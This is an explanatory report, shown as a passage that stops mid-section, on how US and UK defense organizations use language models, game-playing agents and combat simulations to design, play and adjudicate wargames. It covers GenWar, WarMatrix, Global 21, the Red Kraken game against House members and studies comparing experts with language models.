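# Using AI to design, run and adjudicate defense wargames

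## What a defense wargame is and which of its jobs AI is given

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Armed forces have played such games since the 1820s to train officers and to test plans before carrying them out. Defense organizations in the United States and Britain now use AI to write scenarios, play the enemy, decide what happens when the two sides' plans conflict, and sort through the records afterwards.

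There is no generally accepted definition of a wargame. NATO defines it as a simulation of a military operation by any means, which would include a computer simulation with no human players. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses a working definition that includes players, describing a wargame as a "scenario-based warfare model" in which their decisions shape events and are shaped by them. *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), also emphasizes human decision-making. It distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real forces, and from computer modeling, which mostly produces numbers.

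Analytical games help a sponsor answer a question, such as whether a plan will work, while educational games let players practice making decisions. The two purposes can overlap. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed night attacks on convoys and correctly concluded that German submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of attacking from outside the perimeter. It also ran courses for officers about to go on escort duty. The purpose matters when AI makes rulings, because an instructor can correct an odd ruling in front of the class, but in an analytical game it may end up in a report as a finding.

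### One move of a game

The parts of a wargame are easiest to see in a single move, which is one round of orders and results. In an invented game, Blue, the friendly side, has a week to get twelve merchant ships to an island garrison. Red, the adversary, has two submarines and wants to stop them.

Before anyone plays, a designer writes the scenario: the map, the forces, the political quarrel behind the fighting, and what each side knows at the start. These choices can settle a good deal in advance. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross complain that design teams tend to pick the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, so that every road leads to war. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

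The Blue cell, the people who play that side, then chooses a route and an escort and writes its orders. The Red cell does the same in another room, without seeing Blue's orders. The UK Ministry of Defence considers this adversarial element perhaps the key characteristic of wargaming, and a lazy or ill-informed Red cell can ruin an otherwise well-made game.

An umpire, or adjudicator, now compares the two sets of orders and decides whether the submarines found the convoy and how many ships they sank. Suppose the umpire rules that Red struck on the second night, sank two ships and lost a submarine. The umpire tells each side only what it would know and updates the map. The next move opens with Blue deciding whether to press on.

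After the last move, analysts go through the orders, the notes and the players' explanations. The sponsor learns more from why Blue thinned the escort, or why nobody considered a second route, than from the two sunken ships, because the umpire decided those losses. In *War Gaming Research Forum*, the proceedings of a meeting at the US Naval War College, Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) report speaker Pete Pellegrino's warning that if you watch the adjudicated output instead of the players' decisions, "you've got your eye on the wrong ball." The output still matters because players react to it, so a silly ruling on the first move spoils every decision that follows.

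### Rigid and free adjudication

Umpires have two basic ways to rule on the convoy. In rigid adjudication, they follow fixed rules, tables or models. For example, a table might call for one die roll per submarine. The submarine sinks no ships on a 1, 2 or 3, one ship on a 4 or 5, and two on a 6. With two submarines, Blue will most likely lose one ship (a 1 in 3 chance), but it could lose none (1 in 4) or as many as four (1 in 36). In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment instead, and might rule that Red sank nothing because the escort commander was experienced and the night was clear.

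Both methods come from Prussia. In the 1820s two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote the instructions for a game they called *Kriegsspiel*, and the chief of the general staff introduced it to the army after a demonstration in 1824. The rules were a heavy burden on whoever ran the game, so later officers devised "Free Kriegsspiel," in which the director relied on expertise instead of charts. This led to a new complaint, which Thomas Spahr and two colleagues at the US Army War College quote in its online journal, War Room: "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

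The trade-off has not changed much since. With a table, both sides can check the result, and two umpires will reach the same result from the same roll. But a table covers only what its designer foresaw. If Blue announces that the convoy carries medical supplies, hoping to shame Red into holding fire, no die roll covers that. Burns and colleagues report that participants in the Naval War College forum found combat relatively easy to adjudicate but had far more trouble with surveillance, signals meant to deter, and information operations, for which umpires lack rules and tables.

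A free umpire can rule on all of these, but the rulings then shape the game as a player's moves do. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University who has studied the records of Cold War games, described to the forum one of the few in which a side used nuclear weapons. The Red players had filed a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order, and the strike went ahead before they had the chance to order it themselves. One participant suspected that the game's mechanics had produced the strike, and thought the control team should have asked Red whether it still wanted to go ahead.

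Many games settle for a semi-rigid method, in which the umpire consults the table first and may then overrule it. But umpires tend to nudge results toward the average, which the UK Ministry of Defence warns can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. In the convoy game, an umpire who always softens the 1-in-36 disaster will never show the sponsor that the garrison could starve.

Computers have traditionally made games more rigid, a full simulation more so than a spreadsheet that calculates losses. Large language models, AI models that learn from text and produce text in reply to instructions, have the opposite effect. They will rule on the medical supplies as readily as on the torpedoes, without relying on a table for either.

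### Why sponsors want change

The ministry's handbook recommends that most wargames be cheap, frequent and small. It describes how the US Joint Staff approached Mark Herman, the designer of a commercial board game called *Gulf Strike*, on the morning in August 1990 when Iraq attacked Kuwait. Herman had an adapted version in play by three that afternoon.

The games that US government sponsors commission are often expensive. CSIS estimates that a typical analytical game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, but concedes that nobody keeps a clear account. Tadross, one of the three authors, heads federal delivery at the AI company Scale AI, so the estimate comes partly from an interested party. Official figures give some support to the lower end of the range. Officials told GAO that most awards from the Pentagon's $10 million-a-year fund to encourage wargaming fall between $200,000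 and $500,000. GAO also asked 42 defense organizations what they had spent on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and the 35 that gave figures reported a total of at least $279 million. GAO does not consider that total reliable, because the organizations are not required to track the cost and some could not separate it from their other work.

Wargames are hard to staff as well as expensive, because the best players are senior, busy and often traveling. A general may not be able to spare a day for a game in Washington, and Chinese or Russian players with real connections to their governments are even harder to find. Sponsors therefore tend to get one large, expensive game instead of several small ones, and CSIS calls such a game "often too big to fail." A single game is a poor basis for conclusions because other players would make different choices, and one run can show that an outcome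 is plausible but not that it is probable. Some sponsors do pay for repetition. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* announces a series of games for one command, the first of them in December 2025 and January 2026. The advocacy group ARI nonetheless argues that the present system cannot iterate or scale fast enough to prepare leaders for crises in which AI speeds up events.

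GAO also found that most organizations were not required to add their wargame reports to the central repository the Pentagon had set up in 2015, and that several officials who work on wargames did not know it existed. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff kept data in separate systems and did not regularly share it with each other. None of the five military services had standard education or qualifications for the people who design and run games. Officials also worried about bias. Staff at one command told GAO that, after a game run by an aerospace contractor, they wondered whether the company was using it to promote systems it was selling. The Department of Defense accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations.

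AI could help with some of these complaints but not others. Software that plays Red or drafts scenarios could plausibly make a second and a tenth game affordable. It will not make the Navy share its files with the Army, and it lets an untrained umpire make mistakes faster. Officials told GAO that they prefer government-owned, non-proprietary game software because they can see how it works. Commercial language models are a poor fit for that preference. The CSIS authors, who want more AI in wargaming, accept that technology alone will not fix a failed analytical process. They ask designers to record their prompts and label their data so that others can repeat the work.

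### Three kinds of AI

News reports tend to call all of it "AI wargaming," but three quite different technologies are in use.

Language models are used for the jobs that consist of words. In the convoy game, a model could write ten versions of the scenario, speak for the island's governor, draft the umpire's ruling and summarize the players' notes. Instructors at the US Army War College have already used language models to help umpire a game about Taiwan. The models are attractive because a single one can do all these jobs without anyone writing rules for it, but it writes fluent rulings whether or not the losses in them make military sense.

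Game-playing agents choose moves. Some use reinforcement learning, in which the program plays the game repeatedly, receives a score each time, and adjusts its choices to raise that score. A Red agent scored on the number of ships it sinks would gradually learn where to wait for Blue's ships. Others use game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent who is also choosing. Suppose Blue must send its ships by one of two routes and Red can watch only one. If Red watches the route Blue takes, it sinks six ships in the north or three in the south. If Blue always takes the safer southern route, Red will learn to wait there and sink three ships every time. If Blue instead goes north one time in three, at random, it loses an average of two ships whichever route Red watches (a third of six, or two thirds of three). No other mix guarantees Blue a lower average loss.

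Agents of this sort need a game that a computer can score and, if they learn by playing, one that it can replay many times with little computation. The amount of practice they need is a constraint, and researchers are working to reduce it. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) highlights a September report of an AI that beat top war-game rivals with fewer practice games and more planning during play. Even a strong agent has mastered only the game it was given, so if the convoy table contains a mistake, the agent will exploit it just as it would a weakness in Blue's plan.

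The third technology is AI that sets up or steers a combat simulation, a computer model that calculates movement, detection and combat from data on forces and weapons. For the convoy, the simulation would take the speed of the ships, the range of the submarines' sonar and the chance that a torpedo hits, and calculate the battle step by step. The US military widely uses AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling. Another simulation, the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM), models whole campaigns, and its users have adapted it as a tool for umpires.

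People write a combat simulation's equations and choose its data, and it doesn't learn from one run to the next, so it is not itself AI. Nor is it a wargame, because in a wargame players make the decisions, and the simulation can be used to determine the outcomes. AI is added when a language model turns a planner's written intentions into the simulation's settings, or when an agent gives orders to the simulated units. Two American projects, GenWar and WarMatrix, combine AI with simulation.

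The distinction matters because one game can contain both. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a Naval War College game with over 700 participants. Modeling and simulation drove its adjudication. AI did not decide the battles, but the staff separately experimented with "super intelligence" tools, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, to analyze the game while it was still running.

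AI can also play Red and help with the analysis in the same event. In *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, Harper (2026) reported plans to pit Marines and other service members against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The human players would also get a language model to help them review their games. Red Kraken, from the CSIS Futures Lab, is another machine adversary.

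### How established the practice is

These uses of AI are recent. On September 29-30, 2026, the U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted what it describes as the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming. At the college's February 2022 forum on adjudication, which had about 40 participants, no talk had AI in its title.

Some institutions still build their own tools. In June 2026 the U.S. Naval War College publicized an AI tool for wargames and combat assessment that its students had developed. In Britain, the Defence Wargaming Centre at Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, runs manual, computerized and hybrid games. For general guidance, its web page still refers readers to the 2017 handbook, which predates large language models. Practitioners disagree about how fast this will change. An October issue of Wargaming Weekly listed an article called "Don't Hold Your Breath on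 AI-Powered Wargaming."

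## AI connected to combat simulations: GenWar, WarMatrix and Global 21

A combat simulation can work out a battle in far more detail than an umpire using a table, but someone has to set it up first. For AFSIM, that means entering each side's forces and tactics, and the terrain. This often takes a team of specialists a month or more, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*. Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar program at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), took a week of AFSIM training and said, "I still can't do anything in it."

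The big models could also be slow to run. Matthew Caffrey, a former chief of wargaming at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalls in Defense News' *US Air Force wants AI to power high-speed wargaming* that the models could not adjudicate four moves in a week. Expert panels made the rulings, and the models kept running after the game ended.

GenWar and WarMatrix both use AI to make AFSIM quicker and easier to use. Global 21 is useful for judging both, because the Naval War College had to fit a detailed simulation into the largest game in its history.

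### GenWar: from a sentence to a simulated battle

Johns Hopkins APL announced its GenWar Lab in October 2025. The lab's simulation tool, GenWar Sim, puts a chatbot between the players and AFSIM. An earlier APL announcement, *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, described the job the tool takes over, in which an analyst would write down how each ship or aircraft should behave, code that into AFSIM and examine the output.

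In the convoy game, the Blue cell might type, "Take the southern route and keep the escorts close." Players who are unsure what to order can first ask the language model for options. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* includes a mock-up in which a Blue team has to choose five assets for a mission, asks for recommendations in plain language and gets a range of options.

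The model then converts the order into inputs for AFSIM. For the convoy, these would include a course, a speed, a distance for each escort, and a rule for what an escort does when its sonar picks up a submarine. The players confirm their orders. Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, explains in Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025) that code APL added to the simulation then reads the commands from a database and carries them out. AFSIM moves the ships and submarines and calculates which vessels detect which others and which torpedoes hit. The result appears in the chat window. If an expert objects that a move was unrealistic, the group can go back one turn and try again. A log lets analysts trace the decisions afterwards.

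APL's main claim is that turning a request into AFSIM inputs now takes minutes instead of a month or more. The lab has given different figures for other tasks. In an earlier announcement, it said it could get a new scenario running in under two weeks and predicted that the whole cycle of planning and playing a game could shrink from months to a few days. Mather and Diaz told AFCEA that the tool produces a ruling in about one minute. This requires someone to have already supplied the map and weapons data.

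Diaz says that traditional modeling studies, which take three months to a year, work at a much different level of detail than GenWar does in a minute. Mather describes GenWar's output as "70% to 80% solutions that are not the answer" but that speed up learning. It is probably fairer to compare GenWar with the quick estimate an expert would give across the table, and GenWar offers more calculation and a better record than that.

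Because language models make things up, APL limits its model to translation, and AFSIM rejects inputs that make no physical sense. Andrew Mara, who heads national security analysis at the laboratory, told Breaking Defense that the AI "can't spin off into 'I landed 16 aircraft on the moon.'"

That will catch an impossible order, but not a possible order that nobody gave. Suppose Blue wants the escorts to stay beside the merchant ships whatever happens, but the model sets them to stay close until they detect a submarine and then chase it. Real escorts could do either, so AFSIM accepts the setting. The escorts chase one submarine, the other sinks three ships, and Blue concludes that the southern route is too dangerous, based on a test of a plan it never chose.

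The confirmation step might catch this, depending on what the players see. If the screen repeats "escorts will remain close," they will agree to it. If it displays the rule for chasing submarines, a naval officer will probably object. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* advertises the tool for "even novice users," who are the least likely to notice the error. APL does not report in its announcements how often the translation matches what the user meant. AFSIM specialists could measure this without much difficulty by coding a few hundred spoken orders by hand and comparing their settings with the model's.

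The question matters more if people use the tool to settle arguments. Diaz suggests that leaders with decades of experience who disagree about a battlefield problem could use GenWar Sim's output to help them decide. Even Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, who wants more AI in wargaming, told Defense News that the risk is strategic analysis reduced to "Here is what an LLM said." With GenWar, that mistake would be harder to see, because players would attribute the result to AFSIM's physics when it depended on how the language model interpreted one sentence.

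Parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community have asked APL for versions of GenWar and SAGE that run on classified networks. SAGE is APL's separate system of AI players.

### WarMatrix: what the Air Force asked for and what it has

WarMatrix is a larger project. The U.S. Air Force's *RFI* (2025), a request for information sent to companies on November 23, called for a "digital sandbox" that could serve hundreds of users and track tens of thousands of ships, aircraft and other entities. Each entity would be an agent that reacts independently to events. Jamming or a cyberattack would have knock-on effects, such as delayed orders and blocked supplies. The Air Force also wanted opponents trained by reinforcement learning, help with drafting and ranking courses of action, and language models to write tasking orders and transcribe commanders' discussions.

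The most quoted number in the Air Force's request, "up to 10,000x real-time," refers to simulation speed. Defense News and DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025) reported it that way, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* said the Air Force wanted as many as 10,000 simulations for every decision. The request sets no number of runs per decision, although it does ask for displays drawn from "millions of possible branches."

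The request was market research, and no contract followed. In an April 14, 2026, update, the Air Force told companies that it did not intend to ask for proposals at that time. A spokesperson had already told Defense News that the government would assemble the system itself rather than outsource the design. This fits the preference for government-owned software that officials expressed to GAO.

The U.S. Air Force slide deck *Department of the Air Force AI Strategy Fast Follow-Project WarMatrix* shows the parts of WarMatrix. Players work through an interface called WarEngine. SPySE coordinates the simulations, including AFSIM. COA Gen uses game theory and reinforcement learning to generate courses of action, and MAGE is the language-model component for research, planning and analysis. As in GenWar, a player can state a commander's intent in ordinary language, and the system checks whether the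 plan is physically feasible. It therefore also fails to detect when a feasible plan is not what the commander intended.

The Air Force first used WarMatrix in a real game at GE 26, a two-week event in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on March 27, 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 participants played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time.

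It is less clear how much of the umpiring people still did. The request had asked for both human-in-the-loop adjudication, in which a person takes part in the rulings, and human-on-the-loop adjudication, in which the software makes them while a person watches and can overrule it. In its account of GE 26, the Air Force says that WarMatrix keeps human judgment central to adjudication. But *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) quotes Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force requirements official, describing a different approach two months earlier. He said the old way was "a bunch of dudes and dudettes sitting around a table" after each move and asking who had won. "Instead of humans doing it," he said, "we can do it virtually." The slide deck promises "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from AFSIM. The Air Force does not report how often the umpires at GE 26 overruled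 the software, which would be the useful number.

Its headline result, on the same slide, is that over 150 users "demonstrated a 70%-80% decrease" in the time needed to develop a wargame or an operational plan. The slide shows no method of measurement. Elsewhere in the deck, the Air Force gives the old timeline as 12 to 18 months, which the same cut would reduce to roughly two and a half to five and a half months, but that timeline is for executing a wargame, not developing one. Lawhead put the old process at six months to a year, which would fall to between five weeks and three and a half months. A single game cannot establish such a saving unless someone timed a comparable game without the software. A large reduction is believable because building scenarios by hand is slow, but the percentage is only a promotional claim until the Air Force explains where it came from.

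### What speed and repetition buy

The speed of 10,000 times real time is a target. At that speed, the computer would finish a 24-hour move in 8.64 seconds, and the moves that took two weeks to play at GE 26 would need about a minute of computing. People spend the rest of the time reading maps, arguing and writing orders, and a sponsor who wants to study their decisions cannot speed that part up by much. The extra speed would fix Caffrey's old complaint, because the ruling on a move would be ready within seconds.

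It would also make moves easy to repeat. One machine could run the same 24-hour move 10,000 times in a day. Lawhead complains that a traditional game yields a "'Monte Carlo' of one." A Monte Carlo study runs a simulation many times with different random draws to see how often each outcome occurs. If an outcome has probability p, the standard error of the estimate after n independent runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). This error is largest when p is one half, where it is five percentage points for 100 runs and half a percentage point for 10,000.

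For the convoy that is a real gain, because 10,000 runs would turn up the 1-in-36 disaster about 280 times.

However, the formula covers only random variation between runs. Suppose the data give each torpedo a 60% chance of hitting when the true figure is 40%. After 10,000 runs the estimate will be within about a percentage point of 60%, and a million more runs will only bring it closer to 60%. Averaging cannot remove the error because every run shares it. Nobody knows the true figure for a future war, so even a simulation repeated many times may give a precise but wrong estimate.

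The runs also do not test decisions that the players did not make. Repeating Blue's orders 10,000 times shows how much the outcome of that plan depends on chance, but not what would have happened under another commander, who might have taken the northern route. AI agents could vary the orders, as the Air Force hopes, but 10,000 games between copies of the same agents would still mostly sample those agents' habits. The half-point error would not apply to human commanders.

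*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports remarks that Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force's head of analysis, made on November 30, a year after the request. Niewood said the service definitely plans to use the same AI tools for Blue and Red. But the fog of war, the confusion in which commanders act, "is not something we really know how to incorporate," even for Blue. Niewood thought AI might help if the Air Force could build personas of commanders and operators. The request had asked companies for software that modeled this sort of confusion. The first general software release is due in winter 2026, and the second in spring 2027.

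### Global 21: the price of a detailed simulation

Global 21 ran 20 hours a day for nine days in support of the commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet. Its simulation suite, Virtual Wizard, had the narrow job of helping adjudicators decide which surface ships each side could find, locate and track, and it did this for only some of the ships.

Even that strained the turn schedule. The college's adjudicators usually work out the results of a move overnight, so a detailed simulation has to run in that time. The staff then check its output, resolve anything odd and turn the data into something players can use. The simulation may also need human decisions partway through a run. Compton and colleagues write that when several models run at once, adjudication starts to look like one continuous simulation, and players may have to make decisions while it runs.

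Their second difficulty was supplying the detail a simulation needs, such as the ships' course, speed and formation and the number of missiles in a salvo. The college's games are mostly about the choices of senior commanders, who might order a group of ships to escort a convoy south without specifying any of this. In GenWar, a language model turns such an order into detailed settings. At Global 21, a few players did this by hand. They served as "Battle Watch" officers for Red and Blue, followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within the limits of the orders.

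This kept people in charge of the tactics but gave the analysts more work. If a Battle Watch officer turned the escorts around, the analysts had to make sure the final report didn't attribute that choice to the fleet commander, whose thinking the game was meant to examine. Several analysts sat with the adjudicators to help distinguish the two kinds of decision.

Using the simulation and the AI analysis tools together required more computers, space and people. The hardest people to find were those who could both run a model and judge whether its results made military sense. A submariner may spot an absurd result that a simulation engineer might miss, but not know which input to change. Compton and colleagues do not quantify the extra staff or money, but they say an organization funded for ordinary turn-based games cannot absorb the cost as routine overhead.

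This is consistent with the Air Force's claim of faster development, because the Air Force counts months of preparation, while the college is describing the people and equipment needed to run the game. A system can shorten preparation and still require more people and equipment during play, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argued in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that adding technology to a game does not by itself make it more rigorous. Players can ask a human umpire why a carrier survived a missile attack and dispute the answer, but people tend to accept a model's ruling, a habit known as automation bias. That ruling may rest on guesses about untested weapons hidden in the model's code. Players may also start trying to beat the algorithm instead of the enemy, and carry what they learn from that into real war plans.

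An Air Force spokesperson responded that WarMatrix avoids the "black box" problem by making its assumptions open to inspection. This partly answers the concern, because a model's bias is the same every time and a patient reviewer can find it, whereas an umpire's bias may never be discovered. But someone has to do the reviewing during the game, before the next move, and Global 21 suggests that few people are able to.

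The college's staff still see uses for simulations. In 2025 they proposed simulating likely engagements in advance, so that umpires could look up a range of outcomes during play. They also proposed using models to work out who detects whom, which depends more on physics than on judgment. They report that Virtual Wizard, which handled detection at Global 21, improved that part of the game. They would simulate in such detail again only where a game's questions depend on results that human adjudicators cannot credibly produce.

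Global 21 used AI at the analysis stage. MAGE, the Multi-Agent Generative Engine, is the Air Force Wargaming Institute's language-model system, and WarMatrix has a component of the same name. Analysts at Global 21 fed MAGE game data over several days, and it helped them identify key findings on the game's research questions. They kept these findings separate from those of other analysts, then compared the two sets.

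The test was sensible, but unfortunately Compton and colleagues do not say how many findings matched, how many MAGE missed or whether it found anything the analysts had overlooked. They concluded that the AI tools were better at describing the game than at judging what mattered in it. In the convoy game, for example, such a tool might correctly report that Blue sent an escort away on the first move and that a submarine got through on the third, but leave out the finding that the first event led to the second.

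The authors partly blame their own records. Adjudicators described the same fight from different viewpoints and called the same ship by its name, its hull number or a three-letter code. The evidence for a single decision might be spread across a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. An experienced analyst who knows the scenario and the note-takers can piece this together, but software can use only what is in the files. The authors recommend giving every unit one identifier, time-stamping each decision and linking it to the player's reasons and the result, and recording who made each observation. These changes would help human analysts immediately and allow a fairer test of the next AI tool.

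They also limit their conclusions to the tools available on their secure network, so it is unknown how much better another model would have done with the same files. The college plans to keep using MAGE as it develops.

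## AI as the adversary: the CSIS Futures Lab's Red Kraken and other machine players

GenWar and WarMatrix can calculate what happens to the enemy's ships, but someone still has to decide where the enemy sends them. The CSIS Futures Lab wants AI to make those decisions too.

In the CSIS essay on democratizing wargaming, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross propose training language models to stand in for people who cannot attend, such as a busy American general or an official in Beijing. Sponsors would save on travel, fees and "grumpy consultants playing the enemy," though they would have to pay people to collect and prepare the training data. Most of that cost comes before the first game, so the savings should grow with each repeat. Jensen and his coauthors imagine every student at a military college planning with a simulated ally and fighting a simulated enemy.

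They also want designers to stop relying on a single starting scenario. If a game opens with China fully mobilized and American forces out of position, China always wins, and the players learn little about how else the crisis might have gone. For the price of one traditional game, they argue, AI could help write several openings, and analysts could see which strategies work across them. Publishing the prompts, as they recommend, would also let another team face the same Red player, which is hard to arrange when Red is a human.

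Tadross's employer, the supplier Scale AI, stood to gain from the idea. The evidence cited that models can imitate people comes from studies in which AI-generated answers resembled the response patterns of different human groups. Matching those patterns is very different from predicting what a government will do in a crisis.

### Red Kraken plays Beijing

On July 21, 2026, CSIS ran a wargame in which members of two House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on China, played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The agent, Red Kraken, was custom-built and trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) says Representative Michael McCaul led the members' side in the closed-door game. Defense One's *Lawmakers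 get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that committee staff also took part. The fullest account is CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding.

The scenario began in summer 2027. Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan during a huge military exercise, and US intelligence saw signs that China was about to attack the transport networks American forces would need to mobilize. Beijing wanted to delay those forces and create domestic political pressure on the US administration.

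Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten "attack surfaces." Half were traditional transport targets, such as roads, airports, freight rail, ports and the systems that track ships at sea. The rest covered newer weaknesses that come with AI: stolen credentials, misinformation, sensor tampering, logistics optimization software, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read). A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent.

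In an invented example, each side has 20 tokens and Washington puts two on every surface. Beijing can put five on each of four surfaces and win all four. Washington leads on the other six by only two tokens each, so it wins none of them. If Washington instead puts four tokens on each traditional target and none on the AI surfaces, Beijing can win all five AI surfaces with 15 tokens. The rule rewards concentration and gives an extra advantage to a side that can see where its opponent has placed its tokens.

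In the real game, the American team first spread its defenses across both groups. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. In the second move, the Americans protected the major transport nodes but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers, carriers and terminals with the government. In the third move, the Americans were still defending a broad front, so Red Kraken attacked the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. By then it was trying to corrupt the data behind American decisions as well as stop traffic.

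The game showed that an agent could find gaps in a defense and shift its attacks toward them. Jensen and Harding go further, writing that it "demonstrated how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing." But attacking gaps requires no knowledge of China. In the invented example, a program could do it with a single rule: attack wherever outnumbering Washington's tokens by three costs the least. The second attack on the ports is better evidence of mimicry, because the Americans had just protected the major transport nodes and a program that only looked for gaps would probably have attacked elsewhere.

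Jensen and Harding also point to real campaigns that resemble the agent's moves. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, maintained access to American transport, energy and water systems, apparently in preparation for a crisis. Another, Silk Typhoon, tried to reach its targets through their IT suppliers. However, Red Kraken drew on records of past Chinese operations, probably including these, and on CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so some resemblance was bound to follow. A fairer test would withhold the most recent operations from the agent, ask it to choose targets, and compare its choices with what Chinese hackers did. Jensen and Harding report no such test in their article, nor do they explain how a lead in tokens became several days of disruption.

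They nonetheless recommend that Congress fund agent-driven games across several agencies, work with think tanks such as CSIS, and test draft bills against a red agent. One lively game may be enough to show a legislator that a well-defended port depends on undefended software. Testing a bill this way needs better evidence, because otherwise its drafters may close the gaps that one agent tends to exploit.

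### Experts grade a machine Russia

Outside experts did grade an AI adversary in a November 2025 game run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model, played Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. A prompt told the model to weigh the interests of various Russian institutions, giving the most weight to the Putin regime, and penalized moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or instability at home. The attachés and four Russia specialists who had not played then judged the model's behavior.

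They found much of it convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude and released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. This split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who worried about losing the public argument.

But the judges thought this Russia was too sensible. It never made a direct nuclear threat or acted disproportionately, and its plans ran without the supply failures and corruption that trouble the real Russian military. Some participants felt that the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. The model's output also contained factual errors. Its Russia claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a maritime safety treaty that has no such provision, an error the Latvian attaché noticed during play. It also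 offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt, which penalized escalation, so the game cannot show how the model would have behaved without that instruction. The judges were rating plausibility, and no human team played Russia for comparison. A more informative test would have a human team and the model each play Russia, then show specialists both sets of moves without telling them which was which.

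### SAGE and Mindgame

Johns Hopkins APL, which built GenWar, has a separate system called SAGE, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine, that can replace every human participant in a game. In its simplest form, SAGE simulates a meeting of the National Security Council in which chatbots play some or all of the officials. They can also play a human player's staff, foreign governments, the enemy's leaders or the umpire, as Breaking Defense reported when testing began in August 2025. A single official could therefore practice handling a crisis alone. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes another platform that uses language models to play open-ended games.

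When chatbots play every role, SAGE can run hundreds of games in days, but it also "loves to go off the rails," according to James Miller, an APL official and former undersecretary of defense. Miller argues that even the crazier outcomes can be thought-provoking. APL's Andrew Mara says the aim is to find outliers and recurring patterns for people to examine, rather than "the answer."

The outliers seem fairly safe to use, because an expert can check whether an odd idea would work, whatever its source. A recurring pattern is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the crisis or only the model's tendencies. Kevin Mather, who heads the GenWar Lab, told SIGNAL Media that APL was studying how well language models can play in wargames, but that whether they can replicate an adversary was a "much harder question." He thought imitating American players would be only slightly easier.

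The opponent in the Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament has to be strong more than lifelike. Players face an agent made by the company Strategy Robot in Command Professional Edition, software that Marine Corps University lists for simulating mainly tactical and operational combat since the Second World War. The agent uses computational game theory. In the convoy game, that meant choosing routes in proportions that Red could not exploit. In Mindgame, according to the Marine Corps announcement quoted by Harper, the agent keeps reassessing the battle and changes its strategy during the game. The organizers scheduled the tournament for December 1, 2026, to April 1, 2027, so full results are not due before spring 2027.

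A win rate against human players would be a clearer measure of how well Red Kraken plays than anything CSIS has reported, but it may partly reflect a scenario that favors one side. In the qualifying rounds of the Commandant's Cup, a separate Marine Corps contest between people, each pair of opponents plays two games at once with the sides swapped. Testing the machine this way would show how much of its success came from its play. Even then, losing to the machine would show Marines a weakness in their plan, but not that a Chinese commander would find it.

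### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Replacing people with language models makes most sense if the models make similar choices. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by giving both the same game. The final sample had 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all far less capable than current models.

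Each team advised the US president during a fictional standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities were, in order, protecting American lives, limiting damage to the carrier group and avoiding escalation. In the first move, teams recommended when to open fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. In the second move, the teams had to plan a response.

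The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate, which gave eight versions of the crisis. For each model, they simulated ten six-person teams in each version, or 80 games. A single model generated each team's discussion and then the team's decision.

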